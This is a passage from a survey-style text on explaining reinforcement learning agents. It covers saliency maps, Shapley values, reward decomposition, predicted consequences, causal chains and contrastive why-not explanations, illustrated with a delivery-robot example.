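A tree needs features with names, and an image has only pixels. For policies that act on images, a common explanation is a *saliency map*, which highlights the parts of the image that most affect the network's output. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made such maps by blurring one small patch of a video game frame at a time and running the network again. The score of a patch is

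S = ½ Σₐ (zₐ − z′ₐ)²

where zₐ is the network's raw score for action a on the original frame, before it converts the scores to probabilities, and z′ₐ is the score on the blurred frame. They repeated this every five pixels and coloured the frame accordingly. A second map did the same for the network's estimate of future reward.

They tested the maps on agents with a known flaw. Some agents learned to imitate an expert from frames in which a few extra pixels gave away the expert's move, while control agents saw random pixels in the same place. The researchers could not tell the two kinds apart by watching them play, but the maps showed a clear difference in all three games. Of 31 students who compared two Breakout agents, 11 correctly picked the control agent as more robust after watching ordinary videos, and 18 did so after seeing the maps.

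Saliency maps are harder to interpret when nobody knows in advance what the agent relies on. In Pong, as the ball approached, the map highlighted the agent's own paddle and almost nothing else. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that beat one predictable opponent. That may be right, but their network had a memory and they blurred only the current frame, so the network could also have been tracking the ball from earlier frames.

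Researchers often drew such conclusions without testing them. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found 46 claims in 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence about agents. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of behaviour, but only three came with a further experiment. Atrey and colleagues then tested three such explanations using editable versions of two Atari games, which let them change the game itself instead of blurring the picture.

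In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks, and strong agents open a tunnel through the wall. The tunnel is bright on the maps, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the bright area should move with the tunnel. Atrey and colleagues tested this by shifting the bricks sideways. The bright area faded when the bricks moved one way and grew stronger when they moved the other way. Moving the ball and paddle too did not restore the original pattern. The agent's response seems to depend on where the tunnel is.

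In saliency maps for an agent playing the maze game Amidar, the displayed score was often as bright as the player's character. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, reset it at intervals, replaced it with random numbers or made it count down. The agent collected different amounts of reward, usually because it died early, but the brightness of the score hardly changed. The maps correctly showed that the score mattered, but not which changes to it would hurt the agent's performance.

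They had also had the impression that enemies grew brighter as they approached the player. Measurements over 1,000 frames showed no consistent relationship between brightness and distance, and moving the enemies had almost no effect on their brightness.

Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are a tool for exploration, not explanation. They tested only three hypotheses about two games, but that is enough to show that a convincing reading of a map can be wrong. The experiments show that people cannot safely infer from the highlighted pixels that the agent has learned a concept such as "tunnel", but not that the maps are wrong about which pixels affect the network.

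In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) tested whether the maps identify the pixels that affect the agent's decision. They objected that Atrey's test relied on people inspecting maps by eye, so they ran automatic tests of five methods on four games. The first test replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. A faithful map should change a great deal, but the map from Greydanus's method changed relatively little when the output layer was randomized. The likely cause is that its formula adds up the changes in the network's output for all actions. Counting only the chosen action made the map far more sensitive to that layer.

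*Explain Your Move* (2019) had already made the same criticism of Greydanus's formula. The paper introduced SARFA, which measures how much hiding a region lowers the probability of the chosen action and combines this with the effect on the other actions.

Huber and colleagues' second test started with a completely obscured frame and uncovered the highest-ranked pixels first, to see how quickly the network's output recovered. SARFA was generally best at finding the pixels that made the chosen action better than the others, while covering one square at a time was generally best at finding those that affected the overall value of the state. Both results held only when the map and the test hid pixels in a compatible way, such as painting them black. Otherwise, the maps did about as well as random ones. A saliency map therefore shows how the output responds to one kind of damage to the image.

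These tests are several years old, but researchers still use the maps. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adapts Greydanus's blurring to measure changes in a different layer of the network instead of its output.

### Shapley values and the choice of baseline

Changing one feature at a time has another weakness, which appears when the robot is at dry/4. If we wet the floor, it still takes Short because the charge is low. If we raise the charge, it still takes Short because the floor is dry. Both features would score zero, even though changing them together makes the robot take Long.

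*Shapley values* avoid this by testing features in every combination. Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 as a way to divide a payoff fairly among players who earned it together. Beechey and colleagues give the example of a parliament whose three parties have 49, 49 and 2 seats. No party has a majority alone, but any two do together, so each gets a third of the credit.

For a policy, the features are the players. We start with every feature unknown, reveal them one at a time and note how much the output changes at each step. A feature's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. The robot has two features, so there are two orders:

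φ(floor) = ½ [v(floor) − v(none)] + ½ [v(both) − v(charge)]

Here v(floor) is the output when only the floor is known, and the other terms are defined the same way. The values of all the features always add up to v(both) − v(none).

A policy needs a complete state, so we have to fill in a value for any unknown feature. One option is to copy the value from a *baseline*, a state chosen for comparison. In the table, the output is 1 if the robot takes Long and 0 if it takes Short, and the state to explain is wet/10.

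| Features taken from wet/10 | Baseline dry/4 | Baseline dry/10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | dry/4, output 0 | dry/10, output 0 |
| Floor | wet/4, output 0 | wet/10, output 1 |
| Charge | dry/10, output 0 | dry/10, output 0 |
| Both | wet/10, output 1 | wet/10, output 1 |
| **Shapley value of the floor** | **0.5** | **1** |
| **Shapley value of the charge** | **0.5** | **0** |

Both columns are correct. Shapley values explain the difference between the actual state and the baseline, so a feature with the same value in both gets 0. That is why charge gets 0 in the last column, not because the policy ignores the battery. Someone who sees only "floor 1, charge 0", without the baseline, could easily think the policy ignores the battery, and might then be surprised when the robot takes Short on a wet floor with a low battery.

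Beechey and colleagues average over the states that the policy visits, weighted by how often it visits them, instead of picking a single baseline. Suppose the robot's four states are equally common. If we know neither feature, the chance of Long is 25 per cent. It rises to 50 per cent if we know only that the floor is wet or only that the charge is 10, and to 100 per cent if we know both. Each feature gets 0.375.

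Now suppose that wet/4 never occurs and the other three states are equally common. The robot then always takes Long when the floor is wet, so the floor gets 0.58 and the charge only 0.08. The policy is the same, but the values also depend on how often each state occurs, so a change in the weather could alter the explanation.

This averaging can even give credit to a feature that the policy doesn't use. In Beechey's example of a car that follows arrows on road signs, the mileage on the sign gets as much credit for a turn as the arrow, because either one is enough to predict what the car does. The alternative is to fill in unknown features without regard to the known ones. Unused features then get zero credit, but the calculation may query the policy on states that cannot occur. Beechey and colleagues prefer the first approach, partly because neural networks rarely ignore an input completely.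 The second seems better for someone who wants to know what the policy responds to, provided the filled-in states make sense.

### Attributing the action, the return or the forecast

The framework first appeared in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023). The 2025 version by Beechey and colleagues has separate calculations for behaviour, outcomes and predictions. To explain an outcome, the calculation hides some features from the agent in the state being explained, lets it choose an action using the remaining features, and works out the expected return. To explain a prediction, the agent acts as usual and the calculation hides the features from the predictor of its return.

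The table applies all three calculations to the robot at wet/10, with the four states equally common.

| What we explain | Neither feature known | Both known | Wet floor | Charge of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of taking Long | 0.25 | 1 | +0.375 | +0.375 |
| Return the robot can expect | 1 | 4 | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| Forecast of its return | 5 | 4 | −2.5 | +1.5 |

The wet floor gets a positive value in the first two rows and a negative one in the third. Knowing that the floor is wet helps the robot choose Long, which improves its return. But a forecaster who learns that the floor is wet expects a lower return, because the robot does better on dry floors. A chart that showed only "floor: −2.5" could mislead someone into thinking the wet floor counted against Long.

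Beechey and colleagues make the same point with noughts and crosses. When both players are perfect, every game ends in a draw, so no square helps predict the result and all nine get a value of zero. Yet in a position where the agent must block a winning line, the outcome calculation gives most credit to the opponent's two marks in that line. Several earlier studies applied Shapley values to an agent's value estimates. In this game, anyone who treated such results as reasons for the agent's actions would conclude that nothing on the board mattered.

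Shapley values for behaviour are also hard to turn into a global explanation. Beechey and colleagues prove that a feature's contribution to an action always averages to zero over all the states the policy visits. For example, the floor's contribution to Long is 0.375 at wet/10 and −0.375 at dry/10.

They warn that the values do not reveal causal mechanisms or the agent's internal reasoning. They also correct a mistake in their 2023 paper, which swapped the contributions of two coordinates in a taxi task. They judge that the paper's discussion of the swapped numbers was still partly right, which suggests that it is quite easy to find a plausible explanation for a wrong attribution.

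The other obstacle is the amount of computation. Every extra feature doubles the number of combinations, so 36 features have about 69 billion. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) train one network to estimate the output when some features are hidden and another to produce the Shapley values directly. In a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, with 53 states, the estimates were close to the exact values. In a version with 36 features and at least 280 billion states, training converged reliably, but nobody can calculate the exact values to check the estimates. One sample explanation from that game looks sensible because it gives most weight to recent guesses and almost none to empty rows, but the Atari experiments showed that looking sensible is weak evidence. Beechey and Şimşek say that user studies are still needed.

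### What the state leaves out

Explanations based on the state identify what the policy responded to, but not the purpose of the response. Mishra and colleagues describe a robot that can carry two boxes but fetches them one at a time. If a user asks when the robot picks up a box, PolicyExplainer answers that the robot does so only when it is carrying nothing. The user can then predict the robot's behaviour, but still doesn't know whether carrying one box at a time serves a purpose or results from a fault in the training.

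Suppose a second delivery robot never slips, but leaves muddy tracks if it takes Short on a wet floor, for a penalty of 8. Short on a wet floor is then worth −2 + 10 − 8 = 0, the same as for the original robot. All the other action values are the same too, and so is the policy. Every surrogate tree and Shapley value in this section, including the Shapley values for return and forecast, would therefore be identical for the two robots, even though one takes Long to avoid a fall and the other to keep the floor clean.

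To tell them apart, we need to look at the rewards. Greydanus and colleagues had to do this with a weak Ms. Pac-Man agent that kept running into ghosts. The saliency maps showed that the agent was not responding to the ghosts, but not why. The researchers then found that the agent received zero reward when a ghost caught it, so the reward did not directly penalise being caught.

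## Why explanations based on rewards and consequences

Saying that the robot took Long at wet/10 "because Long had the highest action value" is true but almost useless, since the policy takes the action with the highest value in every state and the same sentence explains every choice the robot makes. Giving the two values, 4 for Long and 0 for Short, shows how much better Long was, but not why. The robot that avoids leaving mud has the same two values. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a car that swerves in a racing game. Its action values do not show whether it swerved to get closer to the goal or to avoid an obstacle.

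### One value for each kind of reward

Many rewards are sums of several kinds of reward. *Reward decomposition* keeps the kinds separate and learns an action value for each:

Q(s,a) = Σ Q꜀(s,a)

Q꜀(s,a) is the part of the action value that comes from rewards of kind *c*. At wet/10, Long has a value of 4, the sum of −6 for steps, +10 for delivery and 0 for slips. The other robot has a component for mud instead of slips, so the explanations for the two robots now differ. The 0 for slips means little unless it is compared with the −6 for Short, which is done in a why-not explanation.

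According to *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), the idea began as a way to speed up learning. HRA, a 2017 method, trained each component separately because each usually depends on only a few features, which makes it easier to learn. Juozapaitis and colleagues found that separate training can make the components inconsistent with each other. In a small grid world, an agent directly below a treasure kept walking into a wall until time ran out, although moving up would have earned 15 and ended the run. The treasure component was calculated as if the agent would go for the treasure after walking into the wall, and the gold component as if it would go for some gold elsewhere. Their sum therefore overestimated the value of walking into the wall.

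The remedy is to make all the components assume the same future. The algorithm finds the action a⁺ with the highest total value in the new state and uses it to update every component:

Q꜀(s,a) ← Q꜀(s,a) + α [r꜀ + γ Q꜀(s′,a⁺) − Q꜀(s,a)]

Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that each component converges to its correct value under the best policy when the values are stored in a table. Either method would be safe to use for the delivery robot, because it makes no later choices in which different actions could maximize different components.

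They also used the components to look for faults in agents that land a simulated spacecraft, and found two problems that the total value would have hidden. Designers often add *shaping rewards*, extra rewards that guide an agent while it learns. Near the landing pad, the agent's choices should have depended mainly on avoiding a crash, but they depended almost entirely on the shaping rewards for speed and distance. In an HRA agent, some components that should only have been negative had huge positive values, which exposed a fault in the training procedure.

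Reward decomposition works only if the reward has meaningful parts, which a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it does not. Milani and colleagues add that the designer has to split the reward before training starts. *TalkToAgent* (2025) describes a way to split it after training. A language model rewrites the reward function so that it returns each part separately, and the program then simulates the policy and records the parts. This requires the reward function's code and a simulator, but no retraining.

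Sometimes nobody has written a reward function. Saulières describes a 2022 method that learns one from people's preferences between pairs of runs. The result is a readable tree of tests with a reward at the end of each path.

### When the reward arrives

An action value also hides when the rewards will arrive. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, give the example of a drone that can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, going up is worth 3.26 and going down 3.52. The expected rewards at each step explain the difference:

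- Up: 0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26
- Down: 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81

Both routes collect 4 points before discounting, and the drone goes down because the coins arrive sooner.

To get such a list from a neural network, Towers and colleagues replace its single output for each action with N + 1 outputs. The first N estimate the next N rewards, and the last estimates the sum of everything after that. Training moves the first output towards the reward just received, and each of the others towards the discounted estimate that the network makes one step later for the same moment. The agent still chooses the action with the highest total, so the numbers in the explanation determine its choice.

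They made these agents by retraining existing ones on three Atari games. In one run of each game, the new agents scored 3 to 13 per cent higher than the originals. But the explanations apply to the new agents, and a retrained agent may choose different actions from the original in some states even if it scores about the same.

The lists can also show how certain an agent's estimates of reward timing are. In Space Invaders, the agent predicted a reward every eight or nine steps. The nearest rewards appeared as sharp peaks, and later ones were spread over several steps. All rewards in these games were rescaled to 0 or 1, so each expected reward was also the probability of a reward at that step.

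That does not work when rewards vary more. If the robot takes Short at wet/10, its expected rewards are −1 for the first step and +1 for the second. But the actual second reward is +9 in four runs out of five and −31 in the other, when the robot slips.

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025) avoid this by estimating the probability of each event at each future step. For Short, the estimates for the second step would be 0.8 for a delivery and 0.2 for a slip. If each event has a fixed reward, the program can also calculate the expected reward of each kind at each step.

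The method was tested on a simulated taxi that uses one unit of fuel per move and has a 10 per cent chance of getting stuck in traffic on each move. With 10 units of fuel, the method predicted that the taxi would probably pick up the passenger at step 4 or 5 and finish the trip around step 10. With 9 units, it predicted that the taxi would refuel first and pick up the passenger at about step 18 or later. An explanation based on the state could have identified the fuel threshold but not the change of plan. The predictions also showed that the taxi might still refuel after starting with 10 units, because traffic could use up its spare fuel.

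Ruggeri and colleagues consider these explanations reliable because the average errors were tiny, but some errors were much larger. For the probability of dropping off the passenger at a given step, the largest error averaged 0.12 over ten training runs for actions the policy chose and 0.44 for actions it did not choose. Predictions for actions the policy did not choose therefore warrant more caution.

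### Predicted outcomes

Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, had already asked which future events an agent's action values take into account. Their method keeps a *belief map* for each action in each state, which is a list of how often the agent expects to visit every later combination of state and action. It updates the map H whenever Q-learning updates the action value:

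H(s,a) ← H(s,a) + α [1(s,a) + γ H(s′,a⁺) − H(s,a)]

The term 1(s,a) adds one visit to the current state and action. The update is the Q-learning rule with this visit in place of the reward. If the expected visits and action values all start at zero, then multiplying each expected visit count by its reward and summing gives exactly the action value after every update.

The delivery robot's first two runs with Short at wet/10, a delivery and then a slip, brought its estimate to −2.48. The same updates applied to counts of events would give 0.38 expected steps, 0.09 deliveries and 0.1 slips. Multiplied by their rewards, these come to −0.38 + 0.9 − 3 = −2.48. The counts therefore account exactly for the robot's estimate, even though they are badly wrong as a forecast, since Short always takes 2 steps. A simulation would correctly predict 2 steps, 0.8 deliveries and 0.2 slips, but the rewards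 for those add up to 0, which would not explain why the robot rated Short so low at that stage.

This is why the predictions must be learned alongside the values to be faithful to them. Yau and colleagues also prove that the predictions cannot be recovered from the values alone. Suppose an agent can enter either of two rooms, and in each room it can earn a reward of 2 or 1. Entering either room is worth 2, so one cannot tell from these values which room the agent expects to enter. They conclude that no after-the-fact method can provide such explanations. This conclusion is too strong if it includes simulation, since anyone with a simulator can watch which room the agent enters. But a simulation cannot reveal mistaken expectations behind the agent's values.

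An agent's mistaken expectations can be the most useful part of the explanation. Yau and colleagues trained a blackjack agent on a small, fixed set of recorded experience. Its belief map overestimated the chance of going bust after taking another card, which explained why it stopped too early. Simulated games would not have revealed this error, because they would have given the true odds.

The maps are guaranteed to match the agent's values exactly only when those values are stored in a table. Neural networks start from random weights, so their maps can drift away from their values. Yau and colleagues warn that a wrong map could lead people to attribute the wrong intention to an agent and then "correct" it in a harmful way. The later predictors by Ruggeri and colleagues learn separately what will happen under a given policy. They help someone who wants to know the consequences of an action,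 but they may not show what led the agent to choose it.

### Chains from an action to a goal

A list of expected rewards or events does not say how an action contributes to them. Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, provide the connection with *action influence models*, which add the agent's actions to a structural causal model. They demonstrated these on a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II, in which players construct buildings, train soldiers and attack. The method has four steps:

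1. A person draws a graph of causes. Each arrow runs from one variable to another and carries the name of an action, and the last variables in the graph are the ones that bring rewards.
2. While the agent trains, the program uses its recorded experience to fit an equation for each effect. One equation estimates how many soldiers the agent will have if it trains more, given its buildings.
3. To explain an action, the program follows the arrows from that action to the rewards. Building a supply depot increases the number of depots, which allows more soldiers, who destroy enemy units and buildings.
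4. The program shortens the chain. It keeps the variable that the action changes directly, the variables just before the rewards and the rewards themselves, and it drops everything in between.

The chain for the supply depot is already short enough to keep whole. A chain for the robot might go from Long to staying upright to the delivery.

Madumal and colleagues tested the explanations on 120 people in four groups. One group saw only video of the agent playing. Another also saw which variables an action was likely to increase, using a template from 2009. The third group saw standard causal explanations, and the fourth saw more detailed ones. Everyone then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action, scoring 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer.

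| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Standard causal explanation | 10.90 |
| Detailed causal explanation | 10.20 |
| Relevant variables | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

The standard version did significantly better than the relevant variables and no explanation, but the detailed version did not. The gains were modest, since answering "I don't know" every time would have scored 8. People also rated the standard explanations as more complete, sufficient and satisfying than the relevant variables, but their ratings of how well they understood the agent did not differ significantly.

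Trust did not increase significantly on any of the four measures. Madumal and colleagues suggest that people may need more time with the agent, or that the agent may not be a trustworthy player. If it is not, the result does not count against the explanations, because a good explanation of a poor player should not make people trust that player.

The main practical weakness is that someone has to draw the graph by hand. The fitted equations only estimate the strength of the effects along its arrows, so any cause left out of the graph will also be missing from every explanation.

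### Actions that make later actions possible

A follow-up, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), began with how people explain an agent's behaviour in their own words. Thirty participants wrote 240 explanations of agents playing StarCraft II. They most often mentioned the agent's actions and features, followed by something it would do later. One wrote that the agent would want barracks so that it could train soldiers. Psychologists call this an *opportunity chain*, in which A enables B and B causes C. For example, water from a storm can enable ice to form, and the ice causes an accident.

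A *distal explanation* names a later action that the current one makes possible. A neural network predicts this action from the agent's recent states and actions. The explanation includes the predicted action only if it lies on the causal chain of the current action. For example, the explanation might be that the agent trains a soldier because it has fewer soldiers than the best number, 18, and because more soldiers will enable an attack.

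Ninety people then tried all three kinds of explanation, each in a different task. In every task, participants given distal explanations answered a larger share of questions correctly than those given none. Distal explanations did significantly better than the earlier causal explanations only in the task where the participant and the agent had to build something together (81 per cent correct against 50). People's ratings followed the same pattern. In the building task, participants had to say what they themselves should do next, rather than what the agent would do. Knowing the agent's next step probably helps more when the person has to prepare for it, but the study did not test this.

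The follow-up also identifies a deeper problem with action influence models. Their equations describe the environment, so they show why an action would be a good idea but not why the agent chose it. Suppose a faulty robot takes Long in every state. At wet/10, the causal chain would still run from Long through staying upright to the delivery, so the explanation would present the faulty behaviour as a prudent choice. The distal method tries to fix this by taking reasons from a surrogate decision tree and keeping only those that are also on the causal chain. This ties the explanation more closely to the agent's behaviour, but the tree's reasons may still differ from the policy's.

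### Whether a policy has purposes

All these explanations make it natural to say that the robot took Long in order to avoid a slip. One objection is that the policy has no purposes. It maps states to actions, and its rule includes the floor and the charge but not slips or deliveries. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues cite a definition of an intention as a mental state with an aim that the agent commits to, and nothing in a table of four states and four actions seems to fit that definition.

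The objection is stronger because people readily see purposes in behaviour. Miller describes an experiment by Fritz Heider in which people who watched a film of moving geometric shapes attributed intentions, emotions and personalities to them. Yau and colleagues cite an estimate that about 70 per cent of everyday explanations of behaviour refer to intentions. An explanation that mentions a goal will therefore tend to sound right even when it is wrong. Milani and colleagues warn that programs that learn to explain an agent by imitating explanations written by people can produce plausible output, and increase trust, without reflecting how the agent decides.

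Still, there are ways to test whether something has a purpose that do not depend on how an explanation sounds. One test, which Miller takes from the psychologist Tania Lombrozo, is whether it finds another way to reach the same end when something blocks its path. Romeo would climb or knock down a wall between him and Juliet, whereas iron filings would stop at a wall between them and a magnet.

The delivery robot only partly passes this test. When its charge is too low for Long, it takes Short and usually still delivers the parcel. But at wet/10, fitting safer wheels would not make it switch to Short until someone retrained it. It therefore seems more accurate to say that the training flexibly pursues reward, and to treat the policy as a record of what worked under the conditions during training.

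*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proposes a more precise test that separates intended outcomes from side effects. An agent intended an outcome of its action if another action would have been just as good had it guaranteed the same outcome. For example, a robot surgeon operates to save a patient, who dies. Even if the patient had been certain to die without surgery, withholding it would not have been as good as operating, so the surgeon did not intend the death.

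At wet/10, if Short were guaranteed not to end in a slip, its value would rise from 0 to 8, above Long's 4. Avoiding a slip therefore counts as intended. If Short were instead guaranteed to take 6 steps, as Long does, its value would fall to −4, so the length of the trip is a side effect. The test uses only the rewards and probabilities, so it does not show that anything inside the policy represents a slip.

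The reward function is evidence of what the training encouraged, but it does not show that the training succeeded or that the policy will keep serving the same end in new circumstances. "The robot took Long because Short sometimes ended in a penalized slip during training" is longer than "The robot took Long in order to avoid a slip", but it is harder to misunderstand.

Learned values can support a stronger claim only if the agent uses them to choose its actions. An agent trained with Q-learning does, so its reward components help determine its action. Towers and colleagues point out that in other common methods the value estimates act only as a *critic*, which helps train a separate policy. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* shows how to split a critic's estimates by kind of reward, mainly so that designers can find out why learning fails.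 If the delivery robot had such a critic, its −6 for slips could show why the policy moved away from Short during training. The finished policy would choose without using that number, and it might still take Short at wet/10 if training had stopped too soon.

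## Why-not explanations

Someone who asks "Why did the robot take Long?" usually has another action in mind that it could have taken. Philosophers call what happened the *fact* and the alternative the *foil*. A why-not question names the foil, as in "Why not Short?", whereas a plain why question leaves the listener to infer it. Miller gives the example of Elizabeth, who opened a door because she was hot. Being hot explains why she didn't leave the door closed, but not why she didn't turn on the air conditioning, which would also have cooled her.

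### Whether every why question has a foil

Miller reports that most authors on the subject think every why question implicitly contains a "rather than". People tend to ask why something happened when they expected something else, and what they expected is called the foil. The foil also helps the explainer decide which causes to leave out, since any event has far too many to list. *BXRL* (2026), a paper on explaining the behaviour of reinforcement learning agents, adopts the philosopher Peter Lipton's *Difference Condition*, which requires the answer to cite a cause of the event that has no counterpart in the case of the foil. If one building burned while its neighbours did not, oxygen cannot explain the difference, because all of them had it.

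An answer is useless if it addresses a different foil (the contrasting alternative) from the one the questioner had in mind. When asked why he robbed banks, the bank robber Willie Sutton replied that banks were where the money was. This explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner wanted to know why he robbed them at all.

*Why Someone Asked "Why"* (Besch and Gerstenberg, 2026) tested how people infer the foil, the alternative that a why question contrasts with what happened. Two hundred people read 15 short scenes. One group saw a why question about each scene and chose which of three foils the asker meant, while three other groups judged the possible events without seeing the question. The chosen foils correlated most strongly with what people who knew the outcome thought could have happened instead (0.82). The correlation was weaker with what people expected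 beforehand (0.58) and with which alternative was most similar to what happened (0.62).

Of four language models given the same task, Llama 3.1 70B usually picked the most common human choice in 12 of the 15 scenes, GPT-5.2 in 10, and two smaller models in 6 and 5. Stronger models have appeared since, but a program doesn't need to guess which alternative users mean if it can ask them.

Some why questions have no evident foil. Suppose a visitor who has never seen the robot and has no particular expectations asks why it arrived after 6 steps. The natural answer is a chain of causes: the floor was wet, the battery had enough charge, the robot took Long, and Long takes 6 steps. Adding "rather than after some other number" to the question would not help us choose among the causes. Lipton argued that answering "Why P rather than not P?" means giving all the causes of P.

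Miller also cites the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber, who deny that such plain questions have foils. They think people ask plain questions mostly out of curiosity, and contrastive questions when something unexpected happens. A contrast can also be between two objects or two times. If the robot started at dry/10 yesterday and at wet/10 today, the answer to "Why Long today but Short yesterday?" is just that the floor was wet today, because the charge was the same on both days.

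In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021), Krarup, Krivic and colleagues collected 168 questions from 15 people who watched videos of three computer-generated plans. They classed about 90 per cent as contrastive, but the largest category, with 75 questions, covers why an action is in the plan "rather than not being used". That foil is just the absence of the fact, and any why question can have one like it. The claim that every why question has a foil therefore seems true only if such empty foils count. When the asker has a real alternative in mind, it narrows the answer considerably.

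### Two answers to "Why not Short?"

The robot has only two actions, so the foil is clear, but there are still two kinds of answer. The first kind cites conditions on the state, namely that the floor was not dry and the charge was not below 6. This contains the same information as the answer to "Why Long?", because ruling out one action is the same as choosing the other.

Asking why a model gave one output rather than another shortens the answer only when there are more than two possible outputs. Miller imagines a program that sorts images of arthropods. An animal's six legs are enough to explain why the program labelled it a beetle rather than a spider, because spiders have eight. Flies also have six legs, so explaining why the label was beetle rather than fly requires another feature, such as the number of eyes.

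The other kind of answer compares the two actions on each kind of reward, using decomposed action values. Juozapaitis and colleagues call the list of differences a *reward difference explanation*. For the robot at wet/10, it is the bottom row of this table:

| | Steps | Delivery | Slips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | −6 | +10 | 0 | 4 |
| Short | −2 | +8 | −6 | 0 |
| **Long minus Short** | **−4** | **+2** | **+6** | **+4** |

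Long is worse by 4 on steps, better by 2 on delivery because it never fails, and better by 6 on slips. For the robot that leaves mud, Long would be worse by 4 on steps, the same on delivery, and better by 8 on mud.

An agent that follows written rules can give a similar answer without learned values. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) describes a program that schedules nurses and incurs a penalty for each rule it breaks. To explain an assignment, the program checks which penalties it would have incurred without that assignment. One nurse, Zelda, prefers day shifts, and ignoring a nurse's preference adds a 3-point penalty. Forcing the program to give Zelda a night shift would add this penalty, which is a reason for her day shift.

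### Minimal sufficient explanations

Three differences are easy to read, but some agents have ten or more kinds of reward. For these, Juozapaitis and colleagues define a *minimal sufficient explanation*, whose main part is the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages together. Let Δ꜀ be the difference for rewards of kind *c*, and let *d* be the total size of the negative differences. The program looks for the smallest set *M* of advantages such that

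Σ Δ꜀ > *d*, summing over the kinds *c* in *M*

It can find this set by adding advantages, largest first, until their total exceeds *d*. For the robot, *d* is 4 and the advantage on slips is 6, so the explanation can leave out delivery.

The second part of the definition identifies the disadvantages that make every advantage in the set necessary. The program removes the smallest advantage from the set and then finds the smallest group of disadvantages that outweighs what is left. The robot's set has only one advantage, so once it is removed, nothing remains to offset the extra steps. The full explanation is that Long avoids slips, which matters more than its extra steps.

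A lower penalty shows why the second part is useful. If the penalty for a slip were 15 instead of 30, Long's advantage on slips would be 3, less than its disadvantage of 4 from the extra steps. Adding its advantage on delivery brings the total to 5, so the explanation must include both advantages.

Erwig, Fern and colleagues introduced an earlier version with only the first part in *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*. They tested it on an agent that collects fruit on a grid while avoiding lightning, with nine kinds of reward. In the vast majority of comparisons, one kind of reward was enough to explain why the agent preferred one action to another. They contrast their method with one from 2009 that had to show an action was better than every alternative at once. That often takes more reasons, because an action can beat different alternatives for different reasons.

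The size of the explanation also depends on how the designer divides the reward. Suppose the designer split the penalty for a slip into 15 for repairs and 15 for damaged goods. Long's advantage would then be 3 on each, and neither alone would outweigh the steps. The explanation would need two reasons instead of one, even though the robot and its choice would be the same.

### Foils longer than one action

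People often have a whole course of action in mind, but an action value fixes only the first action and leaves every later choice to the policy, which may immediately undo the first. Suppose the robot chose again after every step and could turn back. One step into Short at wet/10, carrying on would be worth −1 + 8 − 6 = 1, while going back and taking Long would be worth −1 + 4 = 3, so the policy would turn back. The reward comparison would then correctly show that starting on Short wastes 2 steps, but it would leave out slips and so wouldn't explain why the robot doesn't take Short all the way.

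van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, turn the user's question into a second policy. In their example, an agent has to cross a grid while avoiding traps and a monster. The user asks why it goes up and then right instead of going right until it reaches a wall and then up. The method has four steps:

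1. In a simulator, the program rewards the actions that the user named and learns action values from those rewards.
2. It adds these values to the agent's own. The *foil policy* chooses actions by the combined values.
3. It simulates the learned policy and the foil policy from the current state.
4. It translates the results into concepts such as "in the forest" or "next to the monster", and reports what happens under one policy but not the other.

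The extra rewards shrink with distance from the starting state, so the foil policy gradually returns to the learned one. The designer sets how quickly this happens and can let the foil policy depart from the user's request when that brings more reward later.

A bigger problem is that the basic version simulates only the most probable path. On a wet floor, the most probable result of Short is a delivery after 2 steps, so the comparison would leave out slips and make Long look pointless. Van der Waa and colleagues mention that a program could track all possible paths instead, which is essential for the robot.

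They also showed 82 people pairs of sample explanations and asked which one better helped them understand the agent. People tended to prefer explanations that covered the agent's strategy and gave plenty of information. The best single action was usually obvious in this example, so explaining it may have seemed trivial. The survey did not test whether either kind of explanation improved understanding.

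Krarup and colleagues handle longer foils by replanning. Their program turns the user's question into a constraint, such as "use this action", and the planner looks for a new plan that satisfies it. The user compares the two plans and can add further constraints. The planner can rearrange everything else around the foil, so the foil isn't undone by an old policy. A learned policy would usually have to be retrained under the constraint, which takes much more work than a few rollouts.

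A foil can also be a complete policy that the user already knows. Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, asked 51 people to predict an agent's moves in a maze from decision trees. Some trees gave every action. Others gave an action only where the agent differed from "Alice", whose simple rule the participants had memorised, and otherwise marked that the agent did the same as Alice.

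People answered faster with the complete tree when it was the smaller one or when both trees were large. Even when the contrastive tree was much smaller, it had no significant advantage. Having to recall Alice's rule may have cancelled out the benefit of a shorter explanation. These trees describe where two policies differ but not why, so the result is only indirect evidence about why-not answers.

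### Showing both outcomes

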